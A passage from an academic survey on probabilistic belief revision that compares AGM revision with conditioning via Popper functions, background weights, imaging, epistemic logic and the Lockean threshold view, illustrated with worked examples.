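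- f(E) is a non-empty part of E.
- If [K] overlaps E, then f(E) = [K] ∩ E.
- If f(E) overlaps F, then f(E ∩ F) = f(E) ∩ F.

The weighting step uses a background distribution Q, like the one in Lindström and Rabinowicz's result. It gives every world a positive weight, including the worlds that the agent is certain are not actual. Her probabilities after learning E are

P_E(w) = Q(w) / Q(f(E)), if w is in f(E)

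P_E(w) = 0, if w is not in f(E)

In other words, she conditions Q on f(E) rather than on E. Before any news, her probability function P is Q conditioned on [K].

Since Q gives every world positive weight, the support of P_E is f(E). The four axioms for revising probabilities then follow quickly. Axiom 1 holds because f(E) lies inside E, which gives E probability 1. Axiom 3 holds because logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds.

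For axiom 2, suppose P(E) > 0. Then some world in [K] is in E, so f(E) = [K] ∩ E. Conditioning Q on [K] ∩ E is the same as conditioning it on [K], which gives P, and then on E. The new probabilities are therefore P(· | E).

Axiom 4 works the same way, starting from P_E. If P_E(F) > 0, then f(E) overlaps F, so f(E ∩ F) = f(E) ∩ F. Conditioning Q on this set gives the same result as conditioning P_E on F.

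The top of P_E is the revised belief set K∗p, where p is the new information. Gärdenfors's equation K∗p = t(P∗p) therefore holds here too, but the new beliefs determine which worlds can have nonzero probability.

The derivation depends on Q giving no world probability 0. If Q gave 0 to one world in f(E), the agent would be certain that this world was not actual, even though the AGM revision left it open. If Q gave 0 to all of f(E), she would again be dividing 0 by 0.

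### Rebuilding a Popper function from layers

Conversely, when there are finitely many worlds, every Popper function Π that covers all non-empty propositions has this form, and the proof recovers the ranking and the weights from Π.

The first layer, L₁, is the support of Π(· | Ω). The second layer, L₂, is the support of Π(· | R₂), where R₂ is the set of worlds not in L₁. Each later layer is defined in the same way from the worlds that remain, until none are left. The procedure ends because a probability function must give some world positive probability, so each layer contains at least one world. Morgan's coin has two layers, with heads and tails in the first and the edge in the second.

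We rank the worlds by layer, with the earliest layer the most plausible. Then f(E) is the part of E that lies in the first layer E overlaps. To get Q, we give each world w in layer Lᵢ the weight Π(w | Rᵢ), where R₁ is Ω. We then multiply the weights in each layer by its own positive constant, choosing the constants so that all the weights sum to 1.

It remains to check that Q and f give back Π. Let Lᵢ be the first layer that E overlaps. Then E lies inside Rᵢ and Π(E | Rᵢ) > 0. By the multiplication rule for Popper functions, for any proposition A,

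Π(A ∩ E | Rᵢ) = Π(E | Rᵢ) · Π(A | E)

So Π(· | E) is the result of conditioning Π(· | Rᵢ) on E. The support of Π(· | Rᵢ) is Lᵢ, so after conditioning, only the worlds in both E and Lᵢ have positive probability, and these are the worlds in f(E). The probabilities of worlds in Lᵢ have the same ratios under Q as under Π(· | Rᵢ). Hence Π(· | E) = Q(· | f(E)).

With infinitely many worlds, the procedure can fail at the start because every world may have probability 0, as it does for Levi's statistician. Baltag and Smets (2008) also work with the finite case in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, where they compare conditional probabilities of this kind with plausibility models.

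For one agent at one time, then, Gärdenfors's axioms and the two-step construction allow exactly the same responses to news, so no example of a single agent's first response can favour one over the other. The choice between them depends on what we take as basic, and on how we compare different agents or the same agent at different times.

The converse also shows that the Popper function fixes Q's layers and the ratios between weights within each layer. It does not fix the constants, so the ratios between weights in different layers are arbitrary and never affect a revision.

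### Learning "both or neither"

Philippa's surprise at learning that the two items are in the same place shows how the ranking and the weights work together. Rens and Meyer use cases like this to ask how probabilistic revision should handle news that had probability 0.

Suppose Philippa's background distribution gives 0.35 to "only the book", 0.15 to "only the magazine", 0.375 to "both" and 0.125 to "neither". If we condition it on the two worlds she leaves open, "only the book" and "only the magazine", we get her actual probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. The result of the surprise depends on how she ranks "both" and "neither".

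| World | Background weight | Before | After, if "both" ranks above "neither" | After, if the two tie | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the magazine | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.375 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If "both" is strictly more plausible, it is the only world in f(E) and gets probability 1 regardless of the weights. If the two worlds tie, f(E) contains them both, and their weights of 3 to 1 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

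The imaging column uses the version in *Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases*, which splits a world's probability equally among its closest worlds. Moving the magazine turns "only the book" into "both", and moving the book turns it into "neither". These two worlds are each one change away, so each receives 0.35. Each also receives 0.15 from "only the magazine", for a total of 0.5. Oscar would get the same totals from his 0.3 and 0.7.

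With equal splitting, Philippa cannot express the view that both items have probably fallen if she is wrong about the room. Gärdenfors's more general imaging lets her express it, because it allows unequal shares. If three quarters of each world's probability moved to "both", imaging would also give 0.75 and 0.25, but the shares would then serve the same purpose as the background weights.

### Boutilier's weights within each rank

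An early version of the construction comes from computer science. *The Probability of a Possibility* (Boutilier 2013), a 1993 paper later posted online, starts from possibilistic logic, which gives each world a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. The agent leaves open the worlds with degree 1, and the lower a world's degree, the more it would surprise her. Only the ranking of the degrees matters, so they correspond to a plausibility order.

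Boutilier objects to using the ranking alone because it doesn't distinguish between worlds that share a rank. His example is fault diagnosis, where a default rule might imply after some observation that exactly one of three components is faulty. The rule rules out combinations of faults and faults elsewhere in the machine, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which of the three to test first.

He therefore gives each world a probability weight as well. After learning A, the agent considers only the most plausible A-worlds, and its degree of belief in B is the fraction of their total weight that belongs to worlds where B is true. If the three faults had weights of 5, 3 and 2, the engineer would give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and start with the most likely one. He calls these degrees of belief counterfactual probabilities, because they are defined even when the agent is certain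 that A is false.

Boutilier proved that the sentences with probability 1 after such a revision form an AGM revision, and that every AGM revision arises in this way. If A had positive probability before the revision, the result is the same as conditioning on A. He also gave two equivalent forms of the model. The first gives each rank its own probability function, as in the lists of fallback functions that Philippa and Oscar used, except that no world can get positive probability from two functions. The second merges these functions into a single distribution, like Q.

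He regarded the single distribution as a technical device without a reasonable intuitive meaning. Philippa's background weights illustrate his complaint, since the largest, 0.375, belongs to "both", which she is certain is false. If Q were her opinion, she would consider "both" more likely than anything she takes seriously. This does no harm, because the construction never compares weights in different layers. Within one layer, the weights do have a meaning, as the probabilities Philippa would have if she learned only that every more plausible world was ruled out.

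Boutilier also showed that this form of revision is a kind of generalised imaging. It redistributes the probability of the excluded worlds much as conditioning does, but only among the most plausible A-worlds and in proportion to the background weights. This is a counterexample to Gärdenfors's claim that conditioning and generalised imaging are incompatible. But it stretches Lewis's idea of closeness, in which the closest worlds depend on the world the probability comes from. Here the same few worlds receive probability from every excluded world, however little they resemble it.

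### Other rules for the weighting step

We can keep the revision step and assign the probabilities differently. As long as every world in f(E) gets positive probability, the agent's certainties still change as the AGM postulates require. This does not guarantee that her degrees of belief change as conditioning requires.

Rens and Meyer (2015), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Belief Change*, give a rule that does not agree with it. Their agent is thinking about whether a phone call will come, whether her battery will last and whether she can reach a charger. She gives 0.25 to each of four worlds:

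- The call comes, the battery lasts and a charger is within reach.
- The call comes and the battery lasts, but no charger is within reach.
- The call comes, but the battery fails and no charger is within reach.
- None of the three things happens.

She then rules out the two worlds where the battery fails, as she would on learning that it will last. Conditioning gives 0.5 to each remaining world. Rens and Meyer's rule gives 0.567 to the world with the charger and 0.433 to the one without. They argue that an agent who rejects a world should also become less confident in the worlds that resemble it, so most of the rejected world's probability should go to distant worlds. Here the world without the charger is closer to both rejected worlds, so it receives less.

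This breaks axiom 2. It is also hard to defend as a response to news about an unchanged world. The two remaining worlds were equally likely, and the battery would last in both, so the news gave the agent no reason to prefer one to the other.

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic belief revision via imaging*, use imaging to build three rules for revising probabilities, which they call Naive, Gullible and Cunning. According to Rens and Meyer, all three rules first use classical revision to determine which worlds are possible, then redistribute the probability.

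The classical step matters because plain imaging can remove certainties that are consistent with the new information, as it did when Philippa imaged on "the book is on the floor". If she revises by AGM first, "only the book" is the only world her beliefs leave open, so any way of redistributing her probability must put all of it there.

When more than one world remains open, imaging can still give different probabilities from conditioning. The less confident observer gave 0.4 to "only the book", 0.2 to "both" and 0.4 to "only the magazine". Learning that the book is on the floor leaves the first two worlds open. Conditioning gives them two thirds and one third. Imaging moves the whole 0.4 from "only the magazine" to "both", which gives 0.4 and 0.6. The observer is certain of the same things either way, but "only the book" is more probable after conditioning and "both" is more probable after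 imaging.

Rens and Meyer also allow the first step to be a KM update instead of an AGM revision, but a fixed background distribution would work badly there. After the robot's visit to Philippa's room, KM update left "only the book" and "both" open, and her background weights of 0.35 and 0.375 would give them probabilities of about 0.48 and 0.52. Imaging gives the right answer, 0.7 and 0.3, because it uses the probabilities of the earlier worlds. The background weights of the new worlds need not reflect those probabilities.

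### Weights from similarity

Another proposal is to derive the weights from the agent's earlier probabilities and the similarity between worlds. Rens, Meyer and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Belief Revision via Similarity of Worlds*, borrow a law from psychology on which similarity falls off exponentially with distance. One of their rules conditions when the evidence is consistent with the agent's beliefs. When it isn't, each world w where the evidence is true gets a weight proportional to

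the sum of P(v) · e^(−d(v, w)) over all worlds v

where d(v, w) is the distance between the two worlds, such as the number of basic sentences on which they differ.

In their example, Quinton is certain that Keaton has a quail and a raven, and he gives probability 0.5 to Keaton also having a swallow. He then learns that Keaton has no quail. The formula gives probability 0.365 to each of the two worlds with a raven and 0.135 to each of the two without. Quinton's confidence in the raven falls from 1 to 0.73, although the news was only about the quail.

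This rule is a case of the two-step construction, so it satisfies the four axioms. Its ranking has only two layers, one for the worlds the agent had left open and one for those she had ruled out. The weights in the formula do not depend on which surprise has happened, so they can serve as background weights for all the ruled-out worlds. But because these worlds tie in the ranking, any surprise leaves the agent certain only of the news and its consequences, which is the maximal caution that Lindström and Rabinowicz pointed out.

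A finer ranking would let Quinton keep more of his beliefs. If he ranks worlds by how few of his beliefs they make false, the revision step leaves open only the two worlds with a raven, so he stays certain of the raven. Equal weights give each of the two a probability of 0.5. The result therefore depends on whether similarity between worlds determines the ranking or only the weights.

### Who should share a ranking

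The construction has the advantages that it produces a result for every consistent piece of news and agrees with conditioning whenever conditioning applies. Boutilier also gives a reason to let agents assign the zero probabilities that cause the difficulty. An agent could avoid them by giving every contingent sentence a probability below 1, but then only logical truths would be full beliefs. She would lose the computational benefit of reasoning by logical rules, which let her draw a conclusion from accepted premises without checking everything else she knows. That benefit may be worth an occasional mistake if she has a good way to correct it.

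The construction can also remove the non-uniqueness problem. If the revision step depends on the belief set alone, Top Equivalence holds, and K∗p has a unique value. Two agents with the same certainties can still have different weights, so one may end up with a probability of 0.75 where the other has 0.5.

But this version has the same difficulty with Castor and Pollux, because a revision step that depends only on their shared belief set must treat them alike. Each agent could instead have a personal ranking that reflects the evidence. The four axioms would still hold for each agent, but Top Equivalence would fail, and we would again need to know more than the belief set to determine K∗p.

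Rens and Meyer note a related awkwardness in choosing worlds on non-probabilistic grounds alone. An agent may assign probability 0.9 to one world and 0.1 to another, then have to reject the first because of some higher-level reasoning. They separate the logical and probabilistic parts to simplify their analysis, and do not argue that the two must be separate.

### What could justify the weights

The harder question is why an agent should have one set of background weights rather than another. In Philippa's case, when there is a tie, the entire difference between 0.75 and 0.5 comes from the ratio of the weights of two worlds she had been certain were not actual.

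Equal weights are not a neutral choice, because the probabilities they give depend on how finely we describe the worlds. Suppose we split "neither" into two worlds, one with the book lying on the magazine and one with the two side by side. Equal weights for the three worlds give "both" a probability of one third instead of one half, although we have learned nothing new about the room.

A follower of Ramsey or de Finetti could reply that ordinary probabilities also need no justification beyond expressing the agent's opinions, and that the background weights express her opinions about what is likely if she turns out to be wrong. The reply has some force, but betting, the usual test of opinions, is a weaker test here. The bets Philippa accepts reveal her 0.7, but only a bet that is called off unless the items are in the same place could reveal her ratio of 3 to 1. She is certain that it will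 be called off, so she expects to lose nothing by accepting it at any odds.

Opinions on unrelated matters raise another problem. Suppose Philippa gives probability 0.9 to rain outside, which has nothing to do with where the items are. After the surprise about the room, she should still give about 0.9 to rain. The four axioms do not ensure this, because the weights among the worlds she had ruled out are independent of the weights among the worlds she left open. If one uniform distribution supplies everyone's weights, her confidence in rain drops to 0.5, as does that of anyone else with the same certainties. Boutilier saw the problem and held that if A is unrelated to B and C, the old probability of C given B should influence the new one, even if A had probability 0, but he left open how.

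The similarity rule of Rens and colleagues only partly preserves Philippa's confidence in rain. If a difference in the weather counts as one unit of distance, like moving an item, her confidence falls from 0.9 to about 0.68, because the rule moves some of the probability to dry worlds. Imaging keeps it at exactly 0.9, because the closest worlds always have the same weather.

We could therefore let imaging supply the weights, but this violates axiom 4. Suppose that "both" and "neither" tie, whatever the weather, and that Philippa images on the items being in the same place. She gives 0.45 to each of the two rainy worlds and 0.05 to each of the two dry ones. If she then learns that the items are not both on the table on a dry day and conditions on this, she rules out one dry world and the other rises to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If she instead learns both things together and images once, the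 remaining dry world gets the whole 0.1. The two results should be the same, because the second piece of news is compatible with the first.

Philippa can satisfy the axioms and keep her opinion about rain if she changes Q along with P. Suppose that under Q the weather is independent of the room and rain has probability 0.5, and that a forecast then raises her confidence in rain to 0.9. If she applies Jeffrey's rule to Q, rain gets probability 0.9 in every layer and stays at 0.9 after a later surprise about the room. But this works only because the weather and the room were already independent under Q, even among the worlds she had ruled out. Her probabilities for the worlds she leaves open don't determine whether they are independent in the others, so she needs a further judgement about what is relevant to what.

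## Plausibility and probability together in epistemic logic

So far, a theorist has described the agent's revisions from outside. In AGM theory, the theorist can state that q belongs to K∗p, but "q belongs to K∗p" is not a sentence that Philippa or Oscar could believe. Epistemic logic puts such facts into the formal language, using operators for knowledge, belief and, in versions that deal with belief change, conditional belief. B q means that the agent believes q, and B(q | p) means that she would believe q on learning p. The operators can apply to sentences that already contain them, so the language can express that Oscar would believe the book is on the floor if he learned that Philippa believes it. As van Benthem and Smets (2015) point out in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, AGM theory covers only factual beliefs, which are beliefs about matters other than what anyone believes.

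### Truth conditions on a plausibility order

In a model, the agent has an information cell at each world, which is the set of worlds compatible with her information. The cell can include worlds that she believes are not actual. She also has a plausibility order, and if there are several agents, each has her own cells and her own order. Baltag, Renne and Smets (2015) set out the truth conditions for one agent in *Revisable Justified Belief*:

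- The agent knows q if q is true at every world in her cell.
- B q is true if q is true at all the most plausible worlds in her cell.
- B(q | p) is true if q is true at all the most plausible p-worlds in her cell.

Suppose Philippa's cell contains all four worlds. She ranks "only the book" and "only the magazine" together at the top, with "both" and "neither" tied below them. She then believes that exactly one item is on the floor, but she doesn't know it.

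Belief and knowledge can both be defined from conditional belief. Belief is belief conditional on a logical truth. Knowing q is believing a contradiction conditional on ¬q, written B(⊥ | ¬q). Every non-empty set of worlds has most plausible members, and a contradiction holds at no world, so B(⊥ | ¬q) can be true only if the cell has no ¬q-worlds. No evidence, true or false, can overturn knowledge in this strong sense.

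For factual sentences, the third condition is Grove's recipe for revision, so the AGM postulates reappear as laws about conditional belief:

- B(p | p) is always true. This is Success.
- If B(r | p∧q), then B(if q then r | p). This is Superexpansion, and it gives Inclusion when p is a logical truth.
- If B(r | p) and not B(¬q | p), then B(r | p∧q). With Success, this gives Subexpansion, and Preservation when p is a logical truth.
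- If B(⊥ | p), then p is false. This is weaker than Consistency, because a consistent sentence may be true at no world in the cell.
- If B(r | q), then the agent believes B(r | q) whatever she learns, and if not B(r | q), she believes that too. This has no AGM counterpart.

The game theorist Oliver Board proved that a set of axioms equivalent to these, together with the ordinary rules of modal logic, yields exactly the sentences that are true in every such model.

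### Reading the order off conditional probabilities

Baltag and Smets give each agent probabilities instead of an order. They require beliefs to be closed under conjunction, so belief must mean probability 1, and they also want to allow false beliefs. Game theorists often give every possible world a positive probability so that agents never learn something to which they gave probability 0. Baltag and Smets object that in a finite model this turns belief into knowledge, because a sentence then has probability 1 only if it is true at every world, which leaves the agent with no false beliefs to revise.

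They therefore give each agent a Popper function Π on a finite set of worlds. All the information in Π is contained in its values for pairs of worlds, which they call priority degrees:

pr(w, v) = Π({w} | {w, v})

This is the probability of w after learning only that the actual world is w or v. With n worlds, n − 1 of these numbers are enough to determine Π. If Philippa has the background weights from the last section and "both" ties with "neither", her three numbers are 0.7 for "only the book" over "only the magazine", 1 for "only the magazine" over "both", and 0.75 for "both" over "neither".

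The degrees determine the plausibility order. A world w is at least as plausible as v if pr(w, v) is above 0, and strictly more plausible if pr(w, v) is 1. This order is the same as the ranking by layers in the last section, so belief defined as conditional probability 1 coincides with belief defined by the order. When there are several agents, each also conditions on her information cell.

Here, one world is strictly more plausible than another only if the odds in its favor are infinite, so a world can be more probable than another without being more plausible. In an example from Baltag and Smets, Charles has had the chance to take a million dollars from a box, and Alice and Bob each give probability 0.99 to his having taken it. Because 0.99 is less than 1, the world where he took the money and the world where he didn't are equally plausible, and Alice and Bob don't believe that he took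 it.

Conversely, any finite plausibility order comes from a Popper function. Baltag and Smets define one by setting pr(w, v) to 1 if w is strictly more plausible than v, to 0 if it is strictly less plausible, and to ½ if the two worlds tie. So the same laws of knowledge and conditional belief hold whether the models contain orders or probabilities. For factual sentences that are possible in the agent's cell, these laws include the AGM postulates. The proof assumes that there are finitely many worlds and that belief means probability 1.

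### Beliefs that true information can destroy

The numbers do matter when we ask how well a belief would survive more information. Baltag and Smets call a belief safe if the agent would keep it whatever truth she learned. Some true beliefs are not safe. Suppose Alice is certain that Charles took the money, and even more certain that nobody has looked in the box since. In fact Charles did take it, and Bob has secretly looked. Alice learns that if Charles took the money, Bob knows it. This is true, but it excludes the world she found most plausible, where Charles took the money and Bob did not look. In the next most plausible world Charles left the money, so she comes to believe that he left it.

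The degree of safety of a belief is the lowest probability the agent would assign to it given any true information. Alice's belief has degree 0. Baltag and Smets apply the idea to a game in which player 2 can stop and collect 3, or let player 1 move again. Moving on gives player 2 only 2 if player 1 is rational and 5 if not, so stopping is better as long as the probability that player 1 is irrational stays below one third. But player 2 faces this choice only after player 1 has made a move that seemed irrational, and that surprise may destroy even an initial certainty that player 1 is rational. The belief that player 1 is rational therefore needs a degree of safety above two thirds, which a plausibility order cannot express.

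### Learning as a change of model

The simplest learning event is a truthful public announcement of p, which deletes every world where p is false. Conditioning on p then gives the new Popper function Π′(q | r) = Π(q | p∧r).

Agents are often unsure what kind of event they have witnessed, for example whether a speaker told the truth or lied. Baltag and Smets model this with a second set of priority degrees, between the possible events. Each event has a precondition, which is a sentence that must be true for the event to happen. After the event, the worlds are pairs (w, e) such that w satisfies the precondition of e. The new degree of (w, e) over (v, f) is

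pr(w, v) · pr(e, f) / [pr(w, v) · pr(e, f) + pr(v, w) · pr(f, e)]

This formula multiplies the old odds between the worlds by the odds between the events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic update in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that the formula treats earlier opinions and new evidence as independent sources. If the two conflict outright, the formula gives 0/0, and the new evidence then determines the result.

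The less confident observer, who gave probability 0.6 to the book being on the floor, is now told that it is there. She gives priority 0.9 to the report being true and 0.1 to its being a lie. Her odds that the book is on the floor rise from 3 to 2 to 27 to 2, a probability of about 0.93. The 0.9 measures only the strength of the report, whereas in Jeffrey's rule it would be her final probability. To reach a final probability of 0.9 here, she would need to give the true report a priority of 6/7.

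The rule behaves oddly when an agent was certain beforehand. Suppose Philippa hears that the items are in the same place, which had probability 0 for her, and gives the report's being true priority 0.99 over its being a lie. She concludes that it is a lie, and her probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. If the priority is 1, she believes the report and gives 0.75 to "both". Baltag and Smets similarly note that a partly convincing lie can increase the hearer's existing doubts but cannot overturn a certainty, while a fully convincing lie can. They justify letting a fully convincing lie do this by supposing that old certainties are open to small errors. But then it is hard to see why a long series of independent reports with priority 0.99 should have no effect on Philippa.

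### Static and dynamic revision

Static revision, expressed by B(q | p), gives an agent's new beliefs about the situation as it was before she learned p. Dynamic revision gives her beliefs about the situation after she has learned p, including her own new beliefs. The two agree on factual sentences, because learning p does not change the facts they describe, but they can differ on sentences about belief.

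Suppose the book is the item on the floor, and someone Philippa trusts completely tells her, "The book is on the floor and you do not believe it." Call this sentence s, or b ∧ ¬B b in symbols. It is true, because she gives b a probability of only 0.7. Sentences of this form are called Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore.

In her model, s is true at "only the book" and "both". The first is more plausible, so she selects it when she revises by s, and B(s | s) holds. B(p | p) holds for any p because the most plausible p-worlds are p-worlds, so static revision satisfies Success.

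The announcement then deletes the worlds "only the magazine" and "neither". "Only the book" is now the most plausible world, so she believes b. This makes s false at both remaining worlds, so she also believes that s is false. Dynamic revision therefore violates the success postulate, even though she accepted everything she heard. She believes that s was true when the speaker said it and is no longer true.

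Baltag, Fiutek and Smets (2014) use this case in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision* to criticise an account by Lindström and Rabinowicz, who wanted to keep Success for introspective agents and give up Preservation. Preservation also fails for sentences about belief, which is some reason to suspect it. Before Philippa learns b, she believes that she does not believe it. Although b is consistent with all her beliefs, she has to give up this belief about herself when she accepts b.

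But giving up Preservation doesn't solve the problem with s. If Philippa believed s after learning it, she would believe b. Being introspective, she would also believe that she believes b. Since s includes "Philippa does not believe b", her beliefs would be inconsistent. This argument uses Success, introspection and Consistency, but not Preservation. Lindström and Rabinowicz also proposed that Success concerns the truth of the sentence before the revision. Baltag and colleagues accept this in substance, since it is the static reading.

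None of this refutes the AGM postulates, whose belief sets contain no sentences about belief. But Gärdenfors proved that the postulates become inconsistent if belief sets also contain conditionals of the form "if A, then B", which an agent accepts exactly when revising by A would lead her to believe B. The logic of conditional belief avoids this because its versions of the postulates describe static revision, in which the plausibility order stays fixed.

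Baltag and Smets call their approach dual to Katsuno and Mendelzon's (KM) update. In Baltag and Smets's models, the facts stay the same and only beliefs change. KM update allows the facts to change but leaves out beliefs about beliefs.

### One prior over histories

A model with explicit time can cover both kinds of change. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern work with runs, which are complete histories of the environment's state and the agent's observations at every moment. They replace probability with a plausibility measure, which gives each set of runs a value on an ordered scale where some values may be incomparable. A set must be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Probability functions satisfy this condition, and every plausibility order gives rise to such a measure.

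The agent believes q if the runs where q is true are more plausible than the runs where it is false. For beliefs to be closed under conjunction, the plausibility measure must also satisfy a condition on any three sets A, B and C that do not overlap. If A and B together are more plausible than C, and A and C together are more plausible than B, then A alone must be more plausible than B and C together. Probability often violates this. If three possibilities each have probability 1/3, any two together are more probable than the third, but none is more probable than the other two together. So although plausibility measures generalise probability, the ones Friedman and Halpern use for belief exclude most probability functions.

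The agent starts with a prior plausibility over runs. Each observation removes the runs that it contradicts, and all comparisons among the remaining runs stay as they were. This is the qualitative analogue of conditioning. To get AGM revision, Friedman and Halpern add four assumptions:

- The sentences that describe the environment never change their truth value.
- The prior is a complete ranking, in which any two sets of runs are comparable and a set is as plausible as its most plausible part.
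- Every consistent sentence has some plausibility at the start.
- The agent can observe any consistent sentence, and observing p tells her nothing beyond the fact that p is true.

Friedman and Halpern prove that every AGM revision of a consistent belief set arises from a system of this kind, as the agent's response to her first observation. Conversely, the first revision in any such system satisfies the AGM postulates. Later revisions satisfy them too if all the observations are consistent with each other. This limit arises because Friedman and Halpern assume that observations are always true, so an agent in a static environment cannot observe p and later ¬p.

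They consider the fourth assumption unrealistic. Suppose an agent is often outdoors and rarely in her basement, but her children often leave the basement light on. Given only that the light is on, she is probably outdoors. But if she sees that the light is on, she must be in the basement. To reach that conclusion, she has to condition on having seen the light, not just on its being on. Baltag and Smets's event models can handle this case because the precondition for seeing the light can include her being in the basement.

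### Update as conditioning

KM update is also conditioning, but from a different prior. The facts may now change along a run, and every sequence of states has some plausibility. If two runs start in the same state, the one with the smaller change at the first moment when they differ is more plausible. Runs that start in different states are incomparable. Friedman and Halpern prove that the resulting belief changes are exactly those that satisfy Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates.

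In the example of Philippa's robot, one run starts with only the book on the floor and stays that way. Another starts with only the magazine on the floor and ends with both there. Each is the most plausible run from its starting point that ends with the book on the floor, and neither is more plausible than the other, so both outcomes remain possible.

The rule has an odd consequence for longer histories. In an example that Friedman and Halpern credit to Boutilier, a woman parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but she then finds that the tank is no longer full. Update leads her to conclude that the fuel disappeared after she came out, though she might suspect that her husband borrowed the car. A run in which he took the car has an unusual event early on, so the rule ranks it as less plausible before the missing fuel is considered.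 Update depends only on her current beliefs, which were the same when she came out as when she parked, so it cannot revise her beliefs about the past.

Part of the difference between revision and update depends on the choice of language. The truth value of "the book is on the floor" can change unless the sentence specifies a time, as in "the book is on the floor at time 2". Friedman and Halpern show that if we add times to all the sentences in an update system, the system meets the conditions for revision with two exceptions: the agent can observe only what is true at the present time, and some runs remain incomparable.

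The second exception explains why Preservation still fails in the robot case with times added. If the prior ranked all runs by how little changes in them, the run in which the book was on the floor all along would rank highest, and conditioning would give the AGM result. That would be reasonable if Philippa just saw the book on the floor at time 2, because seeing it there would be evidence that it was there before. It would be a mistake after the robot's visit, because the robot would have made sure that the book was on the floor wherever it had been.

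## Belief as high probability

If belief requires probability 1, Alice and Bob do not believe that Charles took the million dollars, although they put the probability at 0.99. By that standard, hardly anyone believes that their car is where they parked it. Delgrande points out in *Revising Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence* that most drivers would admit to a small chance that someone has stolen or towed the car. Yet when asked where it is, they name the place.

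Alternatively, high probability could be enough for belief. The philosopher Richard Foley called this view the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. On this view, an agent believes a sentence q exactly when P(q) ≥ t, where t is a fixed threshold above ½. If t were ½ or lower, she could believe both a sentence and its negation. If t is 1, the thesis is the same as Gärdenfors's view.

Revision then needs no theory of its own. The agent conditions on p and believes whatever is probable enough afterwards:

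K∗p = all sentences q such that P(q | p) ≥ t, provided that P(p) > 0

Lockean revision, as Shear and Fitelson (2018) call it in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, conditions on new evidence and then counts as beliefs the sentences whose probability is high enough. Conditioning can overturn earlier beliefs because a sentence that contradicts them usually has positive probability. Conditioning on a sentence with probability 0 still requires a Popper function.

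### Why a threshold

Shear and Fitelson find it irrational to believe something you consider improbable, and a shortcoming not to believe something you consider very likely. They also give an argument from accuracy, which they take from Kevin Dorst. Suppose that a true belief earns r points, a false one costs w points, and having no opinion earns nothing. Then believing q has an expected score of

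r · P(q) − w · (1 − P(q))

This is at least 0 exactly when P(q) ≥ w/(r + w). An agent who wants the highest expected total should therefore follow the Lockean thesis with that threshold. If a true belief scores 3 and a false one scores −7, the threshold is 0.7. This also answers the complaint that any threshold between ½ and 1 is arbitrary, since t depends on how bad it is to be wrong compared with how good it is to be right.

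The argument scores each belief separately, with no credit for beliefs that fit together. An AGM theorist will object at this point.

### The lottery paradox

A threshold below 1 brings back the lottery problem that certainty avoids. If t is 0.95 and exactly one of 100 tickets will win, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so the agent believes that each one will lose. She also believes that one will win. Henry Kyburg described the problem in 1961. Raising the threshold does not solve it, because we can always add more tickets.

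The lottery problem also arises with coin tosses. Five tosses of a fair coin can produce 32 sequences, each with a probability of about 0.03. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each sequence that it won't occur, even though one of them must occur.

Closure can fail even when the beliefs are consistent. If X and Y each have probability 0.8 and their conjunction has probability 0.6, an agent with threshold 0.7 believes X and believes Y, but does not believe "X and Y". Closure fails only for conclusions that require combining beliefs. A sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a Lockean agent believes everything that follows from any single belief.

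Foley held that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. If we had to avoid every inconsistency we could recognise, he argued, we could believe little beyond near certainties, because any long list of reasonable but uncertain beliefs probably contains a mistake. Shear and Fitelson agree. An AGM theorist cannot accept this view, because an inconsistent AGM belief set contains every sentence.

To keep this old dispute apart from the question of revision, Shear and Fitelson concentrate on agents whose Lockean beliefs happen to be closed and consistent. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out when this happens if every world has positive probability. There must be a set A of worlds that meets three conditions:

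- P(A) reaches the threshold.
- No proposition has a probability that reaches the threshold but is lower than P(A).
- Each world in A is more probable than all the worlds outside A put together.

A is then the set of worlds the agent leaves open. In one of their examples, four worlds have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.6, the agent believes that the first world is actual, and at 0.9 she leaves the first two open. Her beliefs are closed at both thresholds but not at 0.65, where she believes "the first or the third" and "the first or the fourth" but not "the first".

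Closure also limits how many worlds the agent can leave open. Each open world must have a probability above 1 − t, since otherwise she would believe that it is not actual. So there must be fewer than 1/(1 − t) open worlds, at most 19 at a threshold of 0.95 and at most three at 0.7. Anyone with a threshold of 0.95 who has no opinion about five coin tosses exceeds the limit, because the tosses have 32 possible outcomes. One response, discussed in a later section, is to make belief relative to a question, so that the tosses count only when someone asks about them.

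### The postulates under a threshold

The eight AGM postulates divide evenly. Shear and Fitelson settled the first six, and Eva and colleagues added Superexpansion and Subexpansion.

| Postulate | Lockean revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success | always holds | P(p given p) = 1 |
| Extensionality | always holds | Equivalent sentences have the same probability. |
| Inclusion | always holds | Proof below |
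| Superexpansion | always holds | The same proof, starting from the probabilities after learning p |
| Closure | can fail | Lottery cases |
| Consistency | can fail | Lottery cases |
| Preservation | can fail | Evidence can lower a probability without contradicting the belief. |
| Subexpansion | can fail | The same, after learning p |

Inclusion may come as a surprise, since we might expect probabilistic evidence to support conclusions that do not follow from it by logic. The proof compares the conditional probability of q given p with the probability of the sentence "if p then q", which is false only when p is true and q is false:

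P(if p then q) = 1 − P(p ∧ ¬q) = 1 − P(p) · P(¬q | p) ≥ 1 − P(¬q | p) = P(q | p)

If the agent believes q after learning p, then P(q | p) is at least the threshold t. The prior probability of the material conditional "if p then q" is at least P(q | p), so she already believed the conditional. Her old beliefs together with p therefore entail q, so q is in K+p.

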